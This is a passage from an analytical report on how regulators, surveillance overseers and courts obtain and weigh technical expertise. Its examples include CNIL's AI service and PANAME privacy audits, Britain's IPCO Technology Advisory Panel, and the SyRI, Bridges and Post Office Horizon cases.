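An oversight body that wants to trace real cases through a complicated system eventually needs somebody who can search its database or rerun its model. It can hire that person, borrow one for a few days at a time, or share a team with other public bodies. Courts mostly borrow, by hearing expert witnesses. The usual trade-offs look like this:

| | Hiring | Borrowing | Sharing |
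|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Salaries every year, however much work there is | Fees for the days worked | A part of the team's cost, plus time spent agreeing on priorities |
| **Independence** | Strong, if the body controls its own appointments | Depends on the experts' other clients and employers | Depends on who runs the team |
| **Speed** | Slow to build up, then quick | Quick if a suitable expert is free | Often slow, because several bodies want the same people |
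| **Access to secrets** | Staff can use the body's own legal powers | Requires security vetting or a special legal right | Requires an agreement on who can see what |

A regulator that inspects websites every week should employ people who can do it, but an ombudsman who gets a case involving a machine-learning model once every three years would have little work for a specialist, who would probably quit.

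### Permanent staff at the French regulator

France's data protection authority, CNIL, had 303 full-time posts and a budget of €30.2 million in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Pay accounted for about €26 million. Most of the rest went on unavoidable costs, which left roughly €500,000 for new projects.

CNIL created an AI service in 2023, and six people work there. The service belongs to a technology directorate that also contains a team of technical experts and an innovation laboratory. The directorate has about 33 people, or 11% of CNIL's staff. CNIL spends about €84,000 a year per post on average, so the AI service costs about half a million euros a year if its posts cost the average. That is less than 2% of CNIL's budget and affordable for a national regulator, but too much for a municipal ombudsman.

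The service may soon be too small. In May 2026 the French government planned to make CNIL supervise many high-risk AI systems, including some used in employment, migration and policing, though the plan still needed parliament's approval. CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, wrote that the AI service would need more people. But CNIL gained no posts in 2026, and none of the six it gained in 2025 went to the technology directorate. It used those six mainly for complaints, inspections and public information. That was reasonable for a body that received 20,150 complaints in a year, but it delayed the AI service's expansion.

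Keeping specialists is harder than creating posts for them. AI companies can pay far more than a regulator, and in Britain the government's own AI Security Institute recruits from the same small group of people. CNIL describes a tight labour market and has raised individual bonuses, particularly for its most specialised staff.

About 180 of CNIL's staff, or 59%, joined between 2020 and 2025. CNIL also had 88 more posts in 2025 than in 2019, so only about 90 of these newcomers replaced somebody who had left. The average employee has been there for more than seven years. However, CNIL gives no separate figures for technologists, and a team of six loses a third of its capacity if two people resign.

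### What technologists do during an inspection

CNIL carried out 323 inspections in 2025: 165 on site, 126 online, 27 by questionnaire and document request, and five by summoning representatives to a hearing. About a third of the inspections concerned cybersecurity. The figures cover all areas of privacy law, from shop cameras to hospital files, so they are weak evidence of CNIL's capacity to examine AI.

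CNIL's inspection teams combine lawyers with specialists who audit information systems. The lawyer establishes who is responsible for the data and what legal basis they rely on. The specialist has the organisation's staff open the system, checks what it holds and who can log in, and copies the evidence. Faults that CNIL found in 2025 show why both are useful. Several local authorities ran servers on obsolete operating systems. Some organisations struggled to erase a person's data from every part of their systems, including backups. Even if a lawyer found nothing wrong with an organisation's deletion policy, a technician could search a backup for someone whose data the organisation said it had erased.

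Online inspections need the least cooperation. CNIL's staff visit a website as an ordinary user would, under an assumed identity if necessary, and record what it does. In August 2023 they found that the clothing retailer Shein's site placed some trackers on visitors' devices without consent and did not respect their choices. CNIL fined the company's Irish subsidiary €150 million two years later. CNIL had a great advantage over Australia's Ombudsman in the Robodebt case because its evidence did not depend on anything Shein told it. But an online inspection reveals only what a system does to a visitor, so it could not uncover a risk score that an agency calculates on its own computers.

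CNIL's innovation laboratory does research that can help CNIL decide what to investigate. In January 2025 the laboratory published a comparison of how ten social networks handled users' requests for their own data. Each network followed between 44% and 76.5% of the practices the laboratory considered good.

### Testing whether a model leaks personal data

AI models can memorise parts of their training data. Europe's data protection authorities therefore concluded in December 2024 that privacy law applies to many models trained on personal data. To enforce this, a regulator has to test whether a particular model contains personal data.

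In June 2025, CNIL started a project called PANAME (Privacy AuditiNg of Ai ModEls) to build software for such tests. Its partners are France's cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a team of data scientists that several French public bodies share. A joint effort makes sense because new ways of extracting data from models appear constantly, and six people at CNIL could hardly keep up with them while also advising companies and answering inspectors' questions.

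Researchers commonly use two kinds of test. In an *extraction test*, they give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues with a private detail, such as a phone number. In a *membership test*, they take some records the developer used in training and an equal number of similar records it did not use, then try to tell the two sets apart by how confidently the model handles each record. Guessing would be right about half the time, so if the testers are right 70% of the time, the model has retained something about the individual records.

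Both tests work best when the testers know some of the training data, so a regulator may still need legal powers to get that information from the developer. A negative result also proves less than a positive one. If the testers can't get the model to output a phone number, somebody with a better method still might.

CNIL's annual report, published in May 2026, still used the future tense to describe what PANAME's software would do. CNIL had already released a smaller experimental tool in December 2025 for tracing the ancestry of openly published models. When one developer builds on another's model, memorised data may pass into the new one, and a person who wants their data erased would have to find every descendant.

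### Hired specialists in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's former data protection regulator, the ICO, had its own team for auditing AI. Its *AI audit control library* lists the safeguards the auditors looked for. Among other things, they wanted evidence that an organisation had assessed the privacy risks, hired people with suitable skills and documented the trade-offs it made during development. They also checked that the organisation deleted any sensitive personal data the system had created by accident. Many of these checks resemble those in the Dutch audit framework, and an organisation can satisfy a good number of them with documents.

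The team nevertheless found faults when it audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's sex or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name. The ICO, which published the results in November 2024, made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them.

A filter for protected characteristics is visible on the screen, so the auditors needed access and sensible questions more than advanced statistics. However, the companies had all agreed to take part, and a supplier with something to hide would have had good reason to decline, so the results cannot show how common these faults were across the industry.

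The Dutch data protection authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms in January 2023. The government gave it €1 million for that year, with an increase to €3.6 million planned by 2026. The department looks for risks that cut across several sectors, publishes regular reports on them and helps other Dutch regulators work together. This is especially useful to regulators without specialists, but the department was not designed as a team of investigators.

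### Why British surveillance judges borrow experts

In Britain, police and intelligence agencies need a judge's approval for the most intrusive kinds of surveillance. These judges, called Judicial Commissioners, work with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office (IPCO) also inspects the agencies. The judges are experts in law, but deciding whether surveillance is proportionate can require knowing what the technology collects and whether a less intrusive method would work.

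The *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) by David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data about large numbers of people. Its only recommendation, which Parliament accepted, was to give the new commissioner a panel of security-cleared academics and industry experts.

David Anderson thought the commissioner would also need permanent technical staff. But he argued that the most important expertise would be hard to buy in, because it required people at the very front of their field and a close understanding of the agencies' secret systems and plans. One person is unlikely to meet both requirements, because active researchers are mostly outsiders and people who know the agencies' systems have usually worked for them. A panel can include both kinds of people, and a professor can join it without giving up research.

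Section 246 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Commissioner to ensure that a Technology Advisory Panel exists. The panel advises on how changing technology affects surveillance and on ways to use the powers with less interference in people's privacy. It must answer the Commissioner's questions on these subjects and may also give unsolicited advice. Under section 247, each member has the same right as a Judicial Commissioner to demand information from the agencies.

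The panel decides nothing. Its advice "cannot constrain any decision" of the judges, in the words of IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*.

The panel's members divide their time about equally between advising the judges, joining inspections and following new technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. One early subject was internet connection records, which show the websites and online services someone has used but not what they read or wrote there. The law treats a website's address differently from its content, but engineers can't always separate the two cleanly. In 2019 a panel member advised a judge on this technology before the judge approved the first trial, which required two telecommunications companies to keep such records.

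During an inspection, a panel member mostly helps the inspectors talk to engineers. Muffy Calder, the computer scientist who chairs the panel, told Computer Weekly that inspectors may not know the details of a technology, "so we can help them phrase the question, or indeed understand the answer". This help would have been valuable in several of the cases in the Netherlands and Australia, where officials often gave answers that were literally true but misleading. An expert is more likely to notice what such an answer leaves out.

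### Whether six part-time experts are enough

In 2025 IPCO's panel had six members, each contracted for 20 days a year, for a total of 120 days, or a little over half of one full-time job. IPCO's website has since listed only five members, which would reduce the total to 100 days if their contracts are the same. CNIL's AI service, also with six people, has roughly ten times as many working days.

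The panel has always been this small. Its first chair, Bernard Silverman, put its entire resources at "around one person-year" in the panel's section of IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. That figure seems to include administrative support, since IPCO also reported that members worked an average of 25 days each and that the panel had a half-time secretary.

Members have particularly little time for inspections. If they spend a third of 120 days on them, they have 40 days a year. IPCO carried out more than 380 inspections in 2023, including 38 of intelligence agencies. In 2019, inspectors spent 48 days on four inspections of MI5, the domestic security service, after it admitted serious failures in how it stored data. The three main intelligence agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25.

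Calder is confident that the panel can cope. She told Computer Weekly that members have broad, overlapping expertise and know whom to ask when a question lies outside it. She also works more days than her contract requires. These arrangements work well for advice, because one expert can explain to a judge in an afternoon what a voice-recognition tool can and can't do. They work less well for inspections, where somebody has to spend days with a system to check the agency's description of it. Secrecy also limits the value of the members' contacts, since members can ask a colleague about voice recognition in general but not about a classified system.

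The panel's usefulness also depends on whether it is consulted. In January 2025 the home secretary reportedly ordered Apple to provide a way into its customers' encrypted data. Computer Weekly understood that the Commissioner, Brian Leveson, approved the order without consulting the panel. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny the order's existence, and Calder, who could not discuss the case, said the panel was generally "consulted appropriately".

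If Computer Weekly is right, this was a serious omission. Whether a company can open encrypted data to the police without making it less secure for everyone is a controversial technical question. The panel's right to give unrequested advice is of little use when its members don't know a decision is coming. The Commissioner could easily fix this by promising to consult the panel on every order that would require a company to change its technology.

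### Trust and conflicts of interest

By 2025 the panel had never used its legal power to demand information. Calder said that its work rested on trust, and that more formal arrangements would make it "so much more bureaucratic and formulaic". This argument has some merit. The agencies gave the panel many briefings in its first full year, and engineers who expect a cooperative conversation may volunteer information that a formal demand would not have covered.

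But MI5 has abused this kind of trust. It knew by 2016 that it was handling some surveillance data improperly, but did not tell the home secretary or the oversight bodies for years. Panel members then helped to inspect the systems concerned. In 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had given IPCO false information about a violent agent, and IPCO said MI5 had misled it into changing a draft report. A computer scientist would not have caught that deception, because it had nothing to do with technology. Even so, Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International had the better argument when she told Computer Weekly that overseers must verify as well as trust. Australia's Ombudsman had also trusted without verifying in the Robodebt case.

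Half of the panel's six members in 2025 were academics, and the other half had worked in the defence industry or for intelligence agencies. Critics consider the panel too close to the agencies. Calder replied that members are there for their expertise and do not represent anyone. David Anderson had expected the panel to include some former insiders and thought they would be useful because they know where to look. Anderson's view seems right, provided the other members can challenge the former insiders.

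Current business interests are more troublesome than past jobs. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel's Register of Interests* (2025), one member advised a company on biometric security, including voice recognition, and the panel has advised IPCO on recognising speakers by their voices. Another member ran a consultancy that took on ad hoc commissions. According to Computer Weekly, the consultancy's work includes support for law enforcement and national security.

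Neither entry is evidence of bad advice. But David Anderson had wanted members to have no contracts with the intelligence agencies, and section 247 doesn't require this. The register doesn't name the consultancy's clients, so outsiders can't check whether they include the agencies.

Academics have outside interests as well. In IPCO's *TAP members register of interests January 2023* (2023), one member declared research funding from Huawei and BT, which both have a stake in telecommunications law. By 2025 the only research funding in the register came from public bodies. A complete ban on outside interests would exclude most people who work at the front of their field, the people the panel was meant to bring in. It would be better for members to withdraw from subjects that affect their clients, and for the written advice to record who withdrew.

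Security vetting can give an agency influence over whom its overseer hires or borrows. IPCO once wanted to employ Eric Kind, an expert on the surveillance law, as its head of investigations. MI5 objected because of his work with privacy campaigners, the Home Office refused him clearance, and IPCO abandoned the appointment. A court found the refusal unfair. An overseer of secret agencies needs people with clearance, but it is not fully independent if an agency can effectively veto its investigators.

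Vetting also keeps the pool of available experts small. IPCO invites experts to join its panel and doesn't advertise places. In 2023 one panel member also served as the technical expert on an independent review of the surveillance law.

### An aid for judging whether an AI use is proportionate

In April 2025 the panel published its most practical work on AI, which IPCO (2025) describes as an aid for assessing whether an AI model is a proportionate way to do a particular job. The aid covers four stages, from the first idea to the use of the results. The table applies it to an invented case in which police want software to search 20,000 recorded calls for one suspect's voice.

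| Stage | What the aid covers | A question about the voice search |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether AI is necessary and suitable | Could officers find the suspect's calls from phone records instead? |
| Development | Sensitivity, volume and bias of the data | Did the developers train the software on people with the suspect's accent? |
| Operation | Source of the data, form of the results, human inspection | Does an officer listen to each match, or only see a score? |
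| Exploitation of results | Access, training, use of several models in a row, reporting of harm | Who finds out if the software has matched the wrong person? |

Questions like these help a judge see how a search might intrude on people's privacy. If the software wrongly matches 1% of the calls made by other people, it will produce about 200 false matches, possibly far more than the number of calls the suspect made. If officers listen to every match before they act, they will overhear up to 200 calls that have nothing to do with the case. If they act on the score alone, they might open investigations into innocent people.

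The questions in the Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Assessment Framework* have no correct or incorrect answers, and the framework sets no number of false matches at which a use becomes disproportionate. It does not replace the legal test, according to an IPCO newsletter (IPCO, 2025), and it is not IPCO's official policy. An agency could therefore answer every question thoughtfully and still go ahead with a bad idea. The framework will help most if judges use it to demand specific figures, such as the rate of false matches, before they approve anything.

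The panel had once hoped for something more exact, and soon after it began work it held a workshop on measuring invasions of privacy with numbers. Calder at first expected this to be possible, but later concluded that too much depends on context. For example, anyone writing a formula would have to decide whether a month of one person's messages is more intrusive than an hour of a hundred people's, and a mathematician has no special authority on that question.

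### Sharing a team

In 2020 France created PEReN, the team that works on PANAME, whose data scientists are available to regulators and ministries. In 2022 PEReN helped CNIL build a demonstration of online age checks that protect privacy. A pornography site could confirm that a visitor was an adult without learning who they were, and the organisation that vouched for the visitor's age would not learn which site they were visiting. Designing this required cryptography, which a privacy regulator needs too rarely to employ a team of cryptographers.

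PEReN, however, is part of the government and answers to several ministries. This matters little when CNIL examines a foreign social network, but CNIL could hardly rely on PEReN's engineers to investigate one of those ministries. The same limit would apply to any ombudsman or audit office that borrowed technical staff from the administration it oversees.

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum avoids this problem because its four members are all regulators. They keep their own staff and legal powers and pool what they know, as in their 2022 paper on auditing algorithms. In April 2024 they opened a one-year trial service for businesses. A business with a question about AI or digital products that concerned more than one regulator could submit it once and receive a joint answer. This saved businesses from contradictory advice, but it did not give any of the regulators more investigators.

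The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, runs a pool of experts that national authorities can draw on for particular projects. In January 2024 the Board released a free program, developed through the pool, that records the trackers a website uses. Both lawyers and engineers can operate it.

Sharing software is the most promising kind of sharing for bodies with few technical staff, because a program can help every authority in Europe for as long as somebody maintains it, while an expert who joins an inspection helps with one case. PANAME takes the same approach to AI models. However, a program finds only what its designers thought to look for, so somebody still has to notice when a website does something new.

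Authorities can also help each other on a single case. CNIL is supporting the Dutch authority, which leads Europe's supervision of Uber, in its current proceedings concerning the company. European privacy law provides for such cooperation, which solves much of the problem of access to confidential files. Cooperation is harder for regulators in different fields. Denis wrote that French regulators often still have to create procedures for working together, and that their extra consultations add to CNIL's workload.

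### Who makes the decision

A lawyer who cannot follow a technical argument may just accept its conclusion. IPCO's judges can reject the panel's advice, but they need some basis for doing so. Calder told Computer Weekly that nobody had ignored the panel's advice in her time as a member. She meant that the judges take it seriously, and they probably do, but they might also never ignore it because they cannot tell good advice from bad.

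Outsiders cannot check, because most of the advice is secret. In *Technology Advisory Panel*, a list of the panel's publications, IPCO says that much of the advice is too sensitive to release and that the Commissioner decides what to publish. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggested that panel members could appear before parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in private where necessary. Calder was content with the current arrangements. Brown's proposal seems better, since the committee already deals with secret material and a few hearings a year would add little to the panel's work.

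Training helps to some extent. The panel has developed a three-level AI course for the judges and IPCO's staff. The experts have also had to learn, and Calder found it hard to master a surveillance law that was not written for computer scientists. With only 20 days a year, a new member could spend much of the first year learning what the judges are allowed to decide.

CNIL has technical expertise on its governing college, where two of the 18 members are researchers at public science institutes and are responsible for AI and cybersecurity. Neither sits on the committee that imposes the largest fines. Its six members come from France's senior courts and from accountancy. However, an organisation facing a fine can challenge the technical evidence at a hearing before the committee decides. When the British panel gives a judge secret advice, there is no such check unless someone else with technical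 knowledge sees the advice.

Generalists can protect themselves by asking specialists to separate what they observed from what they inferred, and to name a result that would have changed the specialists' minds. This is much easier with at least one technologist on the permanent staff who can question the borrowed ones. A small ombudsman should probably first hire a competent programmer who has worked with databases rather than an AI researcher, since even in the Dutch childcare benefits case a simple database search could have exposed a false answer much sooner.

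## How courts decide cases about software they cannot read

A judge cannot send a programmer to search an agency's database, so courts rely on the evidence that the parties bring. When a case concerns software, one party usually holds nearly all of that evidence. Some courts have ruled against a public body that could not or would not explain its system. Others have let experts examine the software and then chosen between their accounts. The first approach is quicker and much cheaper, but it does not establish whether the software worked.

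### AERIUS and the duty to disclose assumptions

Dutch farms, roads and factories may need a permit if they would add nitrogen to a protected nature reserve, and officials calculate the amount with a program called AERIUS. Environmental groups challenged a series of farm permits. On 17 May 2017 the Council of State, which also heard the childcare benefits cases, ruled that the ministers responsible had to publish the program's choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. It reasoned that people who can't see this information can't effectively dispute a decision that relies on the program, which gives the government an unfair advantage in court.

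For most people challenging a decision made with software, knowing the software's assumptions is more useful than seeing its code. An ecologist who can't program can still dispute an assumption about how far nitrogen travels from a barn. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to software that valued homes for property tax.

Disclosure is easy to accept for AERIUS, because a farmer who studies the calculation and cuts emissions to pass it serves the law's purpose. In its next big case, the Dutch government argued, as the French family benefits fund also did, that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

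### SyRI and the undisclosed risk model

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal scheme that let Dutch public bodies link their records to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Several civil society groups sued the state, joined by a trade union federation. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February, shows that the two sides disagreed about what SyRI was.

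The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. By its account, each risk indicator added points, rarer indicators added more, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a possible hit. One example was a person who had several garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles in a short time. The claimants believed that SyRI used data mining and self-learning software. The state would not disclose the model, its indicators or the data used in particular projects, so the court said it was "unable to assess the correctness" of the state's description. It assumed that SyRI did not use self-learning software at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

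The court then applied the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights:

1. *Did SyRI seriously affect people's private lives?* Yes. A risk report could stay on file for two years and go to the police or prosecutors on request, and nobody had to tell the person about it.
2. *Did the law serve an important enough purpose?* Yes. Fraud was costly, and the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.
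3. *Did the law strike a fair balance between that purpose and privacy?* No. Neither the people concerned nor the court could check how SyRI selected anyone, and no independent body reviewed a whole project before it started.

The third answer also depended on how much data SyRI could use. The law listed 17 categories, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data they left out. The state had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts, so the court saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or a migration background. The state said its inspectorate had validated the model, but the court couldn't check that either.

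The court held that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The judges found a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. Because the court examined the safeguards in the law, the claimants did not have to prove that SyRI put any group at a disadvantage, or even submit a risk score as evidence.

The state may have lost a harmless decision tree because it refused to show it to anyone. That seems fair, since the state had the evidence and chose to withhold it. The judgment left room for some secrecy, because the court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards to make up for it. A government could probably keep its indicators from the public if an independent body with full access checked them first. France's highest administrative court faces a similar dispute over secrecy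 in the pending case about the family benefits fund's risk score.

### Bridges and the test that the police never ran

South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, but the force did not know whether its software was biased. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after encountering the cameras twice in Cardiff.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled mostly in his favour. It held that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

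The force had figures on 290 alerts, 188 for men and 102 for women. About 66% of the alerts for men were false, compared with 82% of those for women. But the force had deleted the data on everyone who didn't match, so it did not know how many men and women the cameras had scanned and could not calculate whether innocent women set off alerts more often than innocent men.

The manufacturer treated the details of its training data as a trade secret. The court understood why, but held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty. Having an officer look at each match before anyone acted on it was not enough either. Although the judges did not find that the software was biased, the force lost on this point because it had never tried to find out, either by itself or through an independent test.

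South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at strict settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones. The Court of Appeal could not have produced that result itself, but it gave the police a good reason to pay for the test by making it unlawful for them not to know whether their software was biased.

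### What the Horizon trial had to decide

The Post Office said that its accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran, was "robust". It blamed shortfalls in branch accounts on carelessness or dishonesty by the subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches. Alan Bates and 554 others sued, and the High Court had to decide whether this explanation was true.

The judge, Peter Fraser, had long experience of technical disputes but was not a software engineer. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, begins with 15 questions that the two sides' lawyers had agreed on in March 2018. Three of them were especially important:

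- Could bugs, errors or defects in Horizon cause false shortfalls in branch accounts?
- Was Horizon robust and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls?
- Could the Post Office or Fujitsu change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing?

Because the questions covered the whole system, one trial could settle points common to hundreds of claims. At the trial, the Post Office took the first question to be whether bugs had caused the claimants' shortfalls. Fraser rejected this reading because the agreed wording concerned what bugs could do in any branch. The narrower reading would have forced the claimants to trace particular bugs to particular accounts before the court had decided whether Horizon could produce such errors.

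The claimants hired Jason Coyne as their IT expert, and the Post Office hired Robert Worden. They wrote separate reports, and also joint statements that listed where they agreed and disagreed.

### The fight over the error log

Fujitsu's engineers kept a record of faults called the Known Error Log. The claimants asked for it by name, and the Post Office gave a series of reasons for not handing it over. Fraser goes through them one by one:

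| When | The Post Office's position | What emerged |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | The log was irrelevant, if it existed at all | A Fujitsu manual had described it in January 2001 |
| October 2016 | It existed but had nothing to do with the claim | Both experts found it highly relevant |
| July 2017 | It was not under the Post Office's control | The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu gave it access for court cases |
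| October 2017 | It was a "red herring" about matters such as faulty printers | It described many faults that could affect branch accounts |
| Disclosure questionnaire | Earlier versions of the entries no longer existed | Fujitsu still had them, and the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 in October 2019, after the trial |

Much of this came from Fujitsu, whose statements the Post Office repeated without checking them properly. In October 2017, the Post Office's own barrister ended the deadlock by suggesting that the experts inspect the log while the legal argument over it remained unresolved. Worden later called the entries "a rich source of evidence".

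When Coyne read the log at Fujitsu's premises, he found references to a second set of records, called PEAKs, in which engineers described how they had investigated and fixed each problem. Nobody on the claimants' side had known to ask for these. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 of them two weeks before the experts' reports were due.

The Post Office disclosed other records far too late. During the trial, a Fujitsu employee identified a PEAK about one of the disputed bugs. The Post Office's lawyers kept it for two months and handed it over one working day before Coyne testified. Fraser thought this should have taken no more than two or three days. In fairness to the Post Office, he also noted that the claimants had never formally applied for a disclosure order.

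The claimants did not ask to reopen the trial when the 5,000 log entries appeared. Fraser wrote that he would probably have refused such a request, because the parties needed a decision and other people's cases were waiting. An ombudsman or regulator could have continued investigating, but a court has to stop taking evidence at some point. An owner that discloses slowly can therefore keep evidence out of a judgment, even if it eventually hands everything over.

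### Counting the bugs

Before the litigation, the Post Office had acknowledged two bugs in Horizon. By the end of the trial, Worden accepted 11. Coyne gave evidence that there were 29 relevant bugs, 21 of which had a lasting effect on branch accounts.

One bug the experts examined, named after the Dalmellington branch, could make Horizon count the same cash delivery more than once. It occurred at least 114 times in 88 branches between 2010 and 2015 before anyone discovered it. The Post Office argued that such errors were only "transient", because staff later sent the branch a correction. But this process protected a subpostmaster only if someone noticed the error and corrected it properly.

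The experts agreed that Horizon was relatively robust by 2019. This was weak evidence about earlier years, because Fujitsu had changed the system constantly. A list of its software releases had 19,842 entries, and both experts estimated 20 to 25 changes a week. Fraser concluded that the original version, in use until 2010, had not been remotely robust, and that bugs had caused false shortfalls under both that version and its successor.

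### How the judge chose between the experts

Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence, partly because of how each expert had treated a witness called Richard Roll. Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said he had been able to change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses denied this was possible, and Worden wrote that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu's witnesses then corrected their statements and admitted Roll was right, but Worden did not change his opinion. Fraser called this a particularly egregious failure of impartiality, because an expert should not decide which side's witnesses to believe.

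He also found faults in Worden's logic. Worden listed 18 "countermeasures" that protected branch accounts from errors, and one of them was that subpostmasters would notice mistakes in their own figures. The claimants' barrister suggested to him that, by the same reasoning, the lawsuit itself was a countermeasure. Both experts agreed that subpostmasters could not always identify the cause of a shortfall from the information they had.

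Worden's statistics were the hardest part for a lawyer to judge. He compared the expected cost of bugs with the claimants' total shortfalls of about £18 million, and reasoned that bugs expected to cost much less than that could explain little of the total. Fraser answered that nobody had agreed to such a threshold, and that the claimants blamed many bugs, each of which had cost some branches smaller amounts.

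The claimants had also argued that even a small chance of error would produce losses like theirs, and arithmetic supports them. Suppose that 12,000 branches use a system for 200 months, and that it creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts. Of the 240 false shortfalls that result, a random group of 555 branches would have about 11. But people join a lawsuit because they have had a shortfall they can't explain, so the 555 claimants might have nearly all 240. A system that is right 99.99% of the time can therefore still cause many of the losses that reach a court.

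Fraser made a statistical mistake of his own. By his reading, 77% of the disputed corrections that the Post Office had made to subpostmasters' transactions involving the bank Santander were right. Worden thought this meant that the process worked well. Fraser replied that roughly one correction in four was wrong and that accuracy should be well above 90%. But the 77% covered only disputed corrections, which were the most likely to be wrong. If branches had disputed 400 of 10,000 corrections and 92 of the 400 had been wrong, the known error rate would have been less than 1%. Worden's conclusion didn't follow either, because the Post Office kept no data on how many complaints it upheld.

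This mistake hardly weakens a judgment with so much other evidence behind it. Fraser mostly relied on skills that judges have, such as noticing when an expert answers a different question or refuses to accept a new fact. This approach is risky because an expert's fairness does not show whether they are right about the software. In the Horizon case, the engineers' own records reduced that risk. Without the error log, Fraser would have had to rely much more on which expert was the better witness.

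### What the trial cost

The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case in December 2019, a few days before the judgment came out. Most of this went to legal costs and the investors who had financed the claim. The claimants shared about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each, although the government later set up further compensation. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, said the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its side of the Horizon scandal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Few people who dispute a computer's figures will find hundreds of fellow claimants and an investor to finance their case.

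The judgment also came almost 20 years after Horizon was introduced. The public inquiry into the scandal, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted on the basis of Horizon data. Williams found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. That volume covered the harm to victims and their compensation, and left most questions of responsibility for later.

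### The presumption that computers work

In those criminal cases, a rule about computer evidence favoured the prosecution. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A prosecutor could present a Horizon printout showing a shortfall. The subpostmaster then had to produce some evidence that Horizon was at fault, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's error log.

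Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that the repeal restored the older presumption that computers operate properly. The Law Commission had argued that most computer errors were either easy to detect or came from mistakes in the data people entered. The Dalmellington bug in Horizon is a counterexample, since it went undiscovered for five years.

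Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the change in the law and the introduction of Horizon became "inextricably linked", because subpostmasters had neither the IT knowledge nor the accounting skills to find a fault. This is persuasive for people who pleaded guilty after seeing the printouts, but it explains less about the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010. Her lawyers challenged Horizon, and the jury heard an expert for the defence and a Fujitsu engineer for the prosecution. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, chiefly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew.

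Section 69 would not necessarily have saved her. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. A prosecutor could have met that standard by calling the same Fujitsu engineer. The presumption made it easier to convict subpostmasters, but withholding the records of Horizon's faults probably did more harm in the trials they contested.

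### Where reform stood in 2026

Critics had attacked the presumption for years before the government acted. The barrister Stephen Mason has called it deeply flawed for more than a decade, according to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*. The government asked for evidence on it in January 2025, with replies due by that April. In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, according to Parallel Parliament.

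By March she had a better version, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Nobody would have had to prove that an undisputed text message came from a working phone. This also answered much of the UK government's worry that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, since a fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents.

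Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March after discussions with the justice minister, who preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. The presumption therefore remained in place when the bill became the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* on 8 May (UK Parliament, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, accepted that new rules might be the right method but called what remained an "absurdity". He also asked for changes to the rules for civil cases, because the same problem can arise when a company sues somebody over a debt.

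Arbuthnot quoted a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict procedure for authenticating such evidence. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. That is a good answer to the fear that such rules would cause delay, but it doesn't show how often those countries' courts catch a faulty system.

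Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, asked in the debate how somebody can dispute a computer's output without proper access to the system behind it. New rules could address this by requiring prosecutors to disclose the error log and the record of software changes whenever a defendant seriously disputes a system's figures. The defence would also need somebody who could read them. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government's call for evidence, warned that reform would require money for expertise and for training judges.

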